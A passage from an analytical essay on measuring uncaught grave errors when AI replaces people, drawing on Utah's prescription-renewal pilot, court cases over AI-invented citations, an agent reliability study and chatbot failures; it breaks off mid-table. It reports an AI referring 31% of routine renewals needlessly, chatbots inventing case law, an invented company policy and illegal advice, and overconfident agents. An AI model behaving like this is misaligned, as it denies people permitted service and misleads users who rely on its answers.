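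Seth says AI lacks judgement but does not explain how to measure judgement. If radiologists' judgement prevents grave errors, a trial that counts missed harm should show a difference between radiologists and AI.

### Prescription renewals without a doctor

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor. The company Doctronic began using AI to do this there in January 2026. State and federal laws do not technically allow it, but Utah waived its requirements and the US drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

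According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot handles a renewal by confirming the patient's identity, asking about their medical history and checking a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The permitted drugs exclude addictive ones but include blood thinners, so a wrong renewal could still be fatal.

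Utah plans to reduce doctors' involvement in three phases. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review renewals only after these go to the pharmacy. In the third phase, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in the first phase, so the AI had not yet worked alone.

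The agreement also specifies what the overseers will count.

| What the overseers count | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| How often doctors agree with the AI | Errors the AI and the doctor both make |
| How many requests the AI approves | Whether it should have approved them |
| How often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor | Errors that neither of them notices |
| Complaints, and any harm the company learns of | Harm that nobody connects with the renewal |
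| Patients' satisfaction and the speed of renewals | Errors the patient does not know about |

None of these is a rate of uncaught grave errors. The count of harm comes closest, but it includes only harm that someone reports to the company. If a patient has a fatal bleed after the AI wrongly renews a blood thinner, the family may never suspect the renewal.

Agreement with doctors is similar to average accuracy because it counts every disagreement the same. Doctronic has also graded the disagreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page with a progress report after about three months, notes that none of the disagreements reported to the state was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The state had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. A doctor had to authorise every renewal, so this record cannot show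 what the AI would do alone.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a doctor disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The 97% is biased in the AI's favour because a second doctor reviewed only the disagreements. A second review of the renewals the first doctor approved might also have found errors.

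*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to its medical board, offers a better comparison, reporting that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But the doctors judged the cases from information the AI had collected. According to board minutes published by the State of Utah, one member warned that a patient may leave out part of their medical history. If the AI does not ask about a recent stomach bleed, a doctor who reads its notes will not know about it, and both may approve a dangerous prescription renewal.

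The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state's data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. This is reasonable as long as a doctor can respond quickly. Doctronic's co-founder says the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals, but the earlier results would then no longer show how safe the system is.

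The planned reviews are too small to rule out rare grave errors. If doctors find none in the first 1,250 patients, the rate could still be as high as 24 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which is six times the rate of the careful person in the invented example. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires it to check all of them. If that phase still covers 1,000 patients, doctors will have reviewed only 350 in total, and the rate could be as high as 86 in 10,000 even if they find no grave errors. Reviews done after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy may also come too late to protect the patient.

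Utah's medical board and Doctronic give different accounts of the human standard for renewing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every renewal requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Doctronic says in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both could be right, because the board is describing what doctors should do, while Doctronic is describing what they often do. If many doctors approve renewals after a glance, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than those doctors. The pilot may not show whether it is, because the agreement does not require anyone to count doctors' errors on similar requests.

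Refusing a renewal can be a grave error too. The American College of Physicians warns that wrongly interrupting or continuing a treatment can cause serious harm. Most of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and some patients may run out of a drug while they wait to see a doctor. For them, it may be right to compare the AI with having no doctor available.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and the pilot continued. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the law professor Michelle Mello thought the pilot deserved serious analysis but objected that the state had not planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one and removed a drug from the list. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's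 AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the state also had pilots with three other companies, and two large health systems had joined the experiment.

The independent evaluators could adapt the Swedish method by following patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed and similar patients whose prescriptions a doctor renewed. For each group, they could then count the deaths and hospital stays that better renewal decisions would have prevented.

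## Evidence from legal work

In a lawsuit, the opposing side has good reason to look for AI's mistakes, and a judge reads what both sides file, an outside check that most medical decisions lack. Court cases therefore show which errors such a check catches and which it tends to miss.

The best-known AI error in law is citing a court decision that does not exist. Courts in countries such as the United States and Britain generally follow earlier decisions, so a decision cited in a brief (a written argument to the court) serves as evidence of what the law is. A judge can often recognise a weak argument just by reading it, but an invented decision can make a weak argument look strong, and the judge can discover this only by looking outside the brief. If nobody checks, the court may rely on the invented decision in its ruling, which could send someone to prison in a criminal case, and later courts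 may follow that ruling.

### From a chatbot's answer to a fine

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls Mata v. Avianca the first high-profile case of a lawyer citing legal authority that AI had made up. In 2023 a man was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers needed earlier decisions to stop the court from dismissing the claim. Their research subscription covered few federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. The lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations, according to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

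One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, and it answered that they were. This was a poor test, because the same system had invented the cases, and models often rate their own wrong answers as correct. A search of a legal database would have exposed the problem, but the lawyers did not run one before filing. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that the decisions did not exist. The man's lawyers stood by the decisions and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

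Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He penalized them partly for the original error and partly for defending it after the other side had pointed it out.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025 to find out how common such cases were. It had 116 cases from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, according to the blog post *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). The database's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November.

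Each entry is a decision in which a court discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on made-up content. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. In October, Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in just over nine months of 2026.

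Courts often responded mildly. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 116 record a professional sanction, and 158 list a payment, which can include the other side's legal fees. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. Other entries record only a warning or an order to explain what happened.

The number of cases has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

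He may be right, but we can't tell from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran a sample of complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) through AI-detection software, which flagged more than 18% of those from 2026, according to TechSpot. But such software is unreliable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 4.6% after someone paraphrased the text.

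The database also counts only errors that somebody caught, so it provides little information about uncaught grave errors. A falling count could mean that AI makes fewer errors or that its errors have become harder to spot. The count may partly reflect older software, since a court can take most of a year to punish a bad filing. Because the database leaves out errors that lawyers make without AI, it cannot be used to determine whether AI does better or worse than they do.

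### How often legal research tools make errors

Tests can find errors that no court would have noticed. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three products sold to American lawyers. These products search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, and their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers chose the questions in advance and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals, and answers that gave no source for their main claims, as incomplete.

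| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |

The last row is calculated from the others and changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it gave so few complete answers. Almost half of those answers were wrong or misleading.

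These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. They also don't show how many of the errors were grave, because the study counted all hallucinations equally. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is impossible, so a lawyer would probably notice. It also stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court decided in Robers v. United States. Nothing about that answer looks wrong, so a lawyer could trust it and build a case on it.

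Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a newer test, in which Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, evaluated whole briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A client would care more about these errors than about a wrong citation.

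### Errors that are easy to check and errors that are not

Hicks, who works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, lists what can catch several kinds of error. The table below adapts the list and adds invented quotations.

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | A free online lookup |
| An invented quotation from a real case | A search of the decision's text |
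| A real case that does not support the point | A careful reading of the decision |
| A real case that a later court overturned | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| A needless concession or a missing argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

*ERRORQUAKE*'s severity scale ranks a fictitious court case above a wrong law, but it does not account for who would notice the error. Errors near the top of the scale are the most embarrassing, but those further down can do more harm because they are more likely to go uncaught. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider real cases that a tool misdescribes potentially more dangerous than invented ones.

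As a hypothetical example, suppose a system makes up ten cases and misdescribes ten real ones in every 1,000 citations. If checks catch 95% of the made-up cases but only half of the misdescribed ones, an average of 5.5 errors get through. A new version that never made up cases would halve the total errors from 20 to 10, but an average of five would still get through. Charlotin's count could therefore fall sharply while clients were hardly any safer.

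Many bad filings combine several kinds of error. In Whiting v. City of Athens, a federal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, the briefs included invented quotations and cited real cases that did not support the argument. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the lawyers repeatedly quoted a sentence about frivolous claims from a decision about how to calculate legal fees.

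### Opponents and judges as the outside check

The judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) concerns a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law in it. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used AI to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. He then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. One description still cited a decision for a principle about the financial interests of people who manage others' affairs, although the decision does not mention that principle.

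The lawyer had fixed the part of the error that was easy to check. The defendants had to explain again what was wrong, and he replied that the cases were real and supported his argument.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500. It did not penalize the firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI's work and had trained more than 200 employees. His clients won the dispute anyway, so the false law may not have affected the result.

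In United States v. Farris, the judges found the errors themselves. Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes and was appealing against a ruling that he had played a leading role, which counted towards a longer sentence. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member write a first draft with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind Westlaw, and spent six hours adding to it. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

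In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found that a brief by Farris's lawyer contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar ruling in an earlier case, when it had upheld that ruling. All the cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the errors. The court refused to pay the lawyer, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris, who could not afford to hire a lawyer, had to wait for a new one to write new briefs.

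Checking matters most when the government makes the error, because the government can imprison people. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a civil case about medication coverage, a federal prosecutor's filing contained invented quotations and misdescribed cases. The man suing the department noticed the errors, and the court confirmed them.

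Opposing lawyers, though, have a strong motive to expose only the errors that hurt their own client. If an AI system drops a client's best argument or concedes a point, the other side benefits by keeping quiet. The judge may not notice either, because judges mostly decide between the arguments that the parties present. Opposing lawyers are therefore least likely to expose the errors that Harvey found in AI-written briefs.

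Checking also takes time. TechSpot reports that, compared with before AI, people without lawyers were generating 158% more docket entries (items in a court's record of a case) per court in the first six months of a case by 2025. If courts get busier still, judges may have less time to read the cases cited in each brief.

### What courts require

American courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it. In Leiske, Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote that a signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law, and that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. The law firm Kegler Brown compares Farris with a Seventh Circuit case from the same spring and finds that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish lawyers who fail to do so.

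Some courts also require a statement about the use of AI. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered such a rule for all its cases and rejected it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed one on a single firm for two years after punishing two lawyers. These statements are reliable only if the filer has checked the work. In An v. Archblock, a man representing himself in Delaware insisted that he had confirmed all his citations, but this was untrue, according to Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025).

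Courts tend to be more lenient with people who report their errors. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer noticed errors in his filing before a hearing, but this protected nobody because he did not tell the court. He then blamed an intern, and was suspended for a year and a day, though he had to serve only 90 days.

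### Who has no outside check

People without lawyers have nobody on their own side to read a brief before they file it. If the opponent or the judge catches an error, that protects the other party and the court, but the person who filed it can lose the case. An's motion failed because of his false citations. In a 2023 case in Maine, the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs.

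For these people, AI should often be compared with having no lawyer at all. An AI system could help them even if it made more errors than a lawyer would, and TechSpot quotes a federal appeals judge who sees "great promise" in AI for access to justice. But it could also leave them worse off than submitting a plain account of the facts in their own words, which would not contain invented law. They can use a free lookup to catch fake cases, but not to check whether a real case supports their argument.

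Clients who rely on private advice have even less protection, because no opponent or judge sees it. Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's tool described certain bankruptcy deadlines as "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late claim even if the other side does not object. That description is probably wrong. A lawyer who believed it might advise a client who had missed the deadline to give up a claim that a court could still have heard. The client would never file the claim, so no judge would discover the mistake and Charlotin would have no decision to record.

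A law firm that wants to use AI for such advice has to create the missing check itself. It could have experienced lawyers answer a sample of clients' questions without seeing the system's answers, and then compare the two. This would take much longer than checking citations, but it could reveal omitted arguments and abandoned claims that a citation check would never find.

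## Evidence from customer service

Like private legal advice, a company's answer to a customer's question usually has no outside check. If an AI system gets the answer wrong, the customer may find out only after losing money. Most such errors do limited harm, but a few could be grave, such as giving a customer's new address to a violent ex-partner who calls support.

The best measurements of this kind of work come from simulations. Failures of real chatbots are less well measured, but they include errors a simulation can miss.

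### A simulated airline service desk

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. In one test, τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and changes flights, cancels them or pays refunds according to the airline's rules. The other test, GAIA, has 165 questions for a general assistant, which must browse the web, read files or run programs to answer them. Each model did every task five times.

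The researchers used twelve measures under four headings.

| Heading | What they measured | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same result, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and a similar cost | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survived when tools failed, data formats changed or the customer used other words | Simulated failures in about a fifth of tool calls, renamed data fields and had an AI model reword the requests |
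| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how severe the breaches were | Had an AI judge read the record of each task |

The measure of consistent results works like this:

consistency = the average, over tasks, of (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Suppose two agents each get 60% of refund requests right. One always succeeds on six requests out of ten and always fails on the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in three of five runs on every request, so its consistency is 0.04. The airline could keep the first agent away from the four kinds of request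 it fails, but it can't do this with the second.

A highly consistent agent can still be unsafe. An agent that always sends refunds to the wrong account would score 1 for consistency, and it would repeat the error for every customer with the same request.

### Small gains in reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline desk and barely on the general questions. All the models were somewhat inconsistent and often failed a task they had solved on another attempt. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

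Most agents recovered well when a tool failed or a data format changed. Some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently, though most leading models coped with this on the airline desk, where an agent has fewer actions to choose from.

Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but every model was still severely overconfident on the airline desk. Recent models had become somewhat better at telling their successes from their failures on that desk, but for most of the 15 models, picking the most confident answers worked no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, an airline that escalated low-confidence cases to its staff would gain little protection. On the general questions, models hardly improved at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest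 got worse.

The safety results were more encouraging. On the airline desk, the judge looked for changes the customer had not authorised, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and cases where the agent bent the rules under pressure. The newest leading models committed these breaches much less often than older ones, and high-severity breaches were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach in all the models.

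Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from always right on realistic tasks.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The overall score averages only consistency, robustness and predictability, so that good results there cannot hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their formula gives such an agent a high score:

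safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity weight of those breaches) = 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99

If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point. Reporting safety separately avoids this dilution, but a safety score of 0.99 still looks good. The study also charts the number of breaches in each severity grade, and those counts are more useful for deciding whether AI should replace a person.

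The grading is lenient. The judge scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions classed scores of 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example. But when the researchers calculated the safety score, they counted everything from 5.5 to 8 as medium, with half the weight of an error in the most severe category. The leaked address would probably count as medium.

### What 26 tasks can show

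The airline desk originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found that 24 had wrong answer keys or unclear instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models looked more accurate and better calibrated on these than on the full set, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Twenty-six tasks are far too few to measure rare errors, even with five runs of each. If an agent made no grave errors on any of them, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 11%.

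The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it may have missed some breaches. The study tested only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each set of tasks. Where possible, it used settings that make a model's output more repeatable, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. No airline staff did the same tasks, which means the study cannot show whether the agents make more wrong refunds than people do.

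Rabanser and colleagues point out that weak reliability matters more when nobody reviews the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable when it works unsupervised. A customer service chatbot usually works without review, because its replies go straight to the customer.

### Chatbots that misinformed the public

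The best-known failures in customer service differ in what went wrong.

| Deployment | Main problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | One false statement about refunds | A tribunal ordered the airline to pay |
| New York City, 2023–2026 | Many wrong answers, some of them potentially grave | The city closed the chatbot |
| Cursor, 2025 | One invented policy | The company corrected it in public |
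| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | A misjudgement about staffing | The bank reversed 45 job cuts |
| Klarna, 2025 | Poor service after cutting costs | The company began hiring people again |

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the discount within a week and spent months trying to get it.

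*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes two chances to avoid the loss. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee that day to ask how large the discount was, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers, but the tribunal disagreed and said customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

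The error was moderate, not grave, and money could put it right. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the error may not have involved a language model. The tribunal made two $10 errors of its own when adding up the fares, one of which replaced a total that Moffatt had worked out correctly. By the ruling's own figures, the damages should have been about $20 higher. People also get refunds wrong, so the lack of a comparison with airline staff matters.

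New York City's chatbot made errors that could have done much more harm. The city launched it in the fall of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), reporters found in 2024 that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. A family turned away for using a voucher would probably never learn that a chatbot had advised the landlord, so nobody would trace the harm to the error. The reporters' tests don't show how many people acted on these answers.

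The city improved some answers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would take. It also warned users not to treat the answers as legal advice, but users can't tell from a general warning which answers are wrong. In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot was still in testing and still not consistently accurate.

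Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced the following month that he would close the chatbot to save money. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice. The new mayor's team had learned of the chatbot from those reports, but the city gave cost and uselessness as its reasons for closing it.

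Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing the chatbot's calibration would have revealed the problem before launch. That is plausible, but they did not test the claim. Someone who knew the answers to a list of legal questions could also have found the problem by asking the chatbot those questions, which is roughly how the reporters found the errors.

The third case concerns Cursor, an AI tool for programmers. In April 2025 its users found that switching devices logged them out. A user who asked why got an email from "Sam", quoted by eWeek, that described "one device per subscription" as a security feature. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Customers who think they are dealing with an employee have less reason to doubt the answer. Fortune reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others complained about the lack of transparency. One of Cursor's founders then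 corrected the claim on Reddit.

The harm to each customer was small. The company's loss could have been much larger, though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* doesn't give the number of cancellations. A company that grades errors by its own losses would rank this error above the advice about housing vouchers, which cost the city little. The severity scale therefore has to include harm to people outside the conversation.

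All three chatbots made false statements, and the airline simulation is poorly suited to finding them. It measures success by whether the bookings in the database end up correct, so an agent that gave Moffatt the wrong rule but left the bookings alone could pass.

### Companies that went back to people

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, reversed its decision to cut 45 customer service jobs in favour of AI. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that the bank called the cuts an "error". The article does not mention any wrong answer to a customer, so the bank seems to have misjudged how much of the work AI could take over.

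Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is probably the most cited example of a reversal. It relied heavily on an AI chatbot for customer service, then began recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that using the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, Associated Press). Information Age reports that customers still wanted to be able to reach a person. A spokesperson said Klarna needed people "for complex, sensitive cases" and was hiring only a "small number" of them (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*).

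Klarna's case only partly supports the argument against average accuracy. It suggests that a company can save money on most conversations and still do badly on the ones that matter most. Grave errors are more likely in sensitive cases, such as fraud reports. But Klarna cited poor service, not dangerous mistakes, and neither Hong nor Bussewitz gives an error rate for the chatbot or the people it replaced. If many customers each got slightly worse service, average customer satisfaction could have revealed the problem.

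The most recent well-known reversal is outside customer service. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. This is closer to a failure to catch errors, because quality control exists to find faults before a car reaches a driver. But the reports don't describe how serious the missed faults were, and Ford still credits AI with part of its recent gains in quality.

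*Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (Abdel-Fattah, 2026) compares Ford, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and IBM and concludes that AI handled routine, high-volume work very well but struggled with the rest. This fits the earlier point that success on easy cases can hide failures on difficult ones. However, the comparison covers companies that reconsidered replacing people with AI, so it cannot show how often AI also copes with difficult work.

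### Deployments that lasted

Some companies have replaced many customer service workers and kept the AI. The software company Salesforce cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, and its AI agents handle half of all customer interactions, according to SHRM, an association for human resources managers. Support costs fell by 17% from early 2025, much less than the 44% cut in staff, and the reason for the difference isn't clear from these figures.

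Cursor also kept using AI for support. Eight months after the invented policy, its chief executive said an AI help desk was handling 80% of support requests from the company's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Employees are a safer group to start with than customers because they can more easily find out whether a policy exists.

Many companies use AI without replacing anyone. The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% had cut staff because of AI. Most had kept about the same number of people while serving more customers.

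These results measure costs, staff numbers and the share of requests the AI handled. They are good evidence that AI can do a large share of the work at a lower cost, but they do not show whether it makes fewer uncaught grave errors than the people who did the work before. A request can count as handled when the AI confidently gives a wrong answer and the customer doesn't come back.

### How often companies rehire

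If companies often rehired the people they had replaced, that would suggest replacement often goes badly. Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how common rehiring is, partly because companies do not always announce it. Published figures range from about 5% to two-thirds, but they measure different things.

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visier, staffing records | Laid-off workers whom the same company rehired, whatever the reason for the layoff | 5.3% |
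| SHL, survey of workers | American workers who say AI replaced them and their employer then asked them back | 19.1% |
| Robert Half, survey of managers | US hiring managers who cut jobs because of AI and later restored the same or similar ones | 32% |
| Careerminds, survey of HR staff | Organisations that laid people off because of AI and have rehired some of them | About two-thirds |

The Visier figure comes from the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, as reported in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). It is the only one of the four figures based on what companies did rather than on survey answers. But it covers all layoffs and does not separate out those due to AI.

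The SHL figure is hard to believe. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) says the survey polled 2,036 employed adults online, about half of them American. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 19.1% would be about 30 million people. Yet Hong reports that US employers cited AI in only about 176,000 announced job cuts from the start of 2025 to October 2026. Announcements miss many job losses, but probably not more than 99% of them. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question or counted a change of duties as a replacement. The headline of Hong's article makes the figure sound more plausible by presenting it as a share of workers replaced by AI, but the article gives it as a share of all American respondents.

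Hong reports the Robert Half survey's 32% as a share of managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI, while TechSpot reports it as a share of all US hiring managers. If 20% of organisations had made such cuts, as in Gartner's survey of customer service, 32% of those would be only about 6% of all organisations. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites about 29% from an earlier Robert Half report, with the highest rate in finance (44%).

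The managers' reasons for restoring jobs also weaken the figure as evidence about errors. According to Hong, 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 39% cited growing demand, which need not reflect badly on the AI. Only the 38% who needed more human oversight and quality control than expected gave a reason directly about mistakes, and the survey did not grade the mistakes by severity.

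Several of these organisations have a commercial interest in the results. Robert Half is a staffing company and SHL sells tests for assessing employees, so both benefit if employers think they cut too many jobs. Gartner's widely repeated figure is a forecast that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire by 2027.

Some of the original layoffs may have had little to do with AI. In a survey reported by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, only 9% of companies said AI had fully replaced certain jobs, and about six in ten admitted attributing layoffs or hiring slowdowns to AI because it sounded better. When such a company rehires, it may simply have more money or more customers.

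Even a reliable rehiring rate would be a poor measure of grave errors. Companies mostly notice rising costs, complaints and unfinished work, and they have no reason to rehire anyone because of harm that nobody traces to the AI.

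## Deciding whether to replace the person

An evaluator who has chosen a human standard, graded the errors and estimated how many grave ones go uncaught still needs a rule for making the decision. One rule is to choose the option with the least expected harm. Another is to reject any option that exceeds a fixed limit on grave errors, and a third is to choose the option whose worst years are the least bad. The rules often agree, but they can lead to opposite decisions when one flaw affects many cases at once.

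### Three decision rules

Choosing the least expected harm means applying the harm formula to future work, with expected numbers of errors instead of counted ones.

With a fixed limit, the employer first rejects every option that lets too many grave errors through, however few minor errors it makes:

expected uncaught grave errors ÷ number of cases ≤ limit

If several options pass, the employer can take the one with the least expected harm.

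The rule about worst years uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. It is the average harm in the worst few percent of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of years:

conditional value at risk = (the sum, over the worst years, of probability of the year × harm in that year) ÷ 0.05

The worst years are the most harmful ones whose probabilities add up to 5%. The evaluator has to use years or other long periods because looking at the worst 5% of single cases adds no information beyond expected harm. In the invented example, the careful person lets an error through in 4.94% of cases, so the worst 5% of cases contain all the harm. The average harm in those cases is therefore 20 times the average across all cases, and it ranks options with so few errors exactly as expected harm does.

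### When the rules disagree

Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a year. A minor error does one unit of harm and a grave error does 1,000, and the number of minor errors is the same every year. The employer sets the limit on uncaught grave errors at the careful person's record of four in 10,000 cases.

One machine makes no minor errors, and its grave errors are independent of each other. Another has a hidden flaw. Each year there is a 1% chance that something triggers the flaw, such as a new drug that many doctors start to prescribe. The machine lets 300 grave errors through in a year when that happens and none in other years.

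| | Careful person | Machine with independent errors | Machine with one repeated flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors a year | 490 | 0 | 270 |
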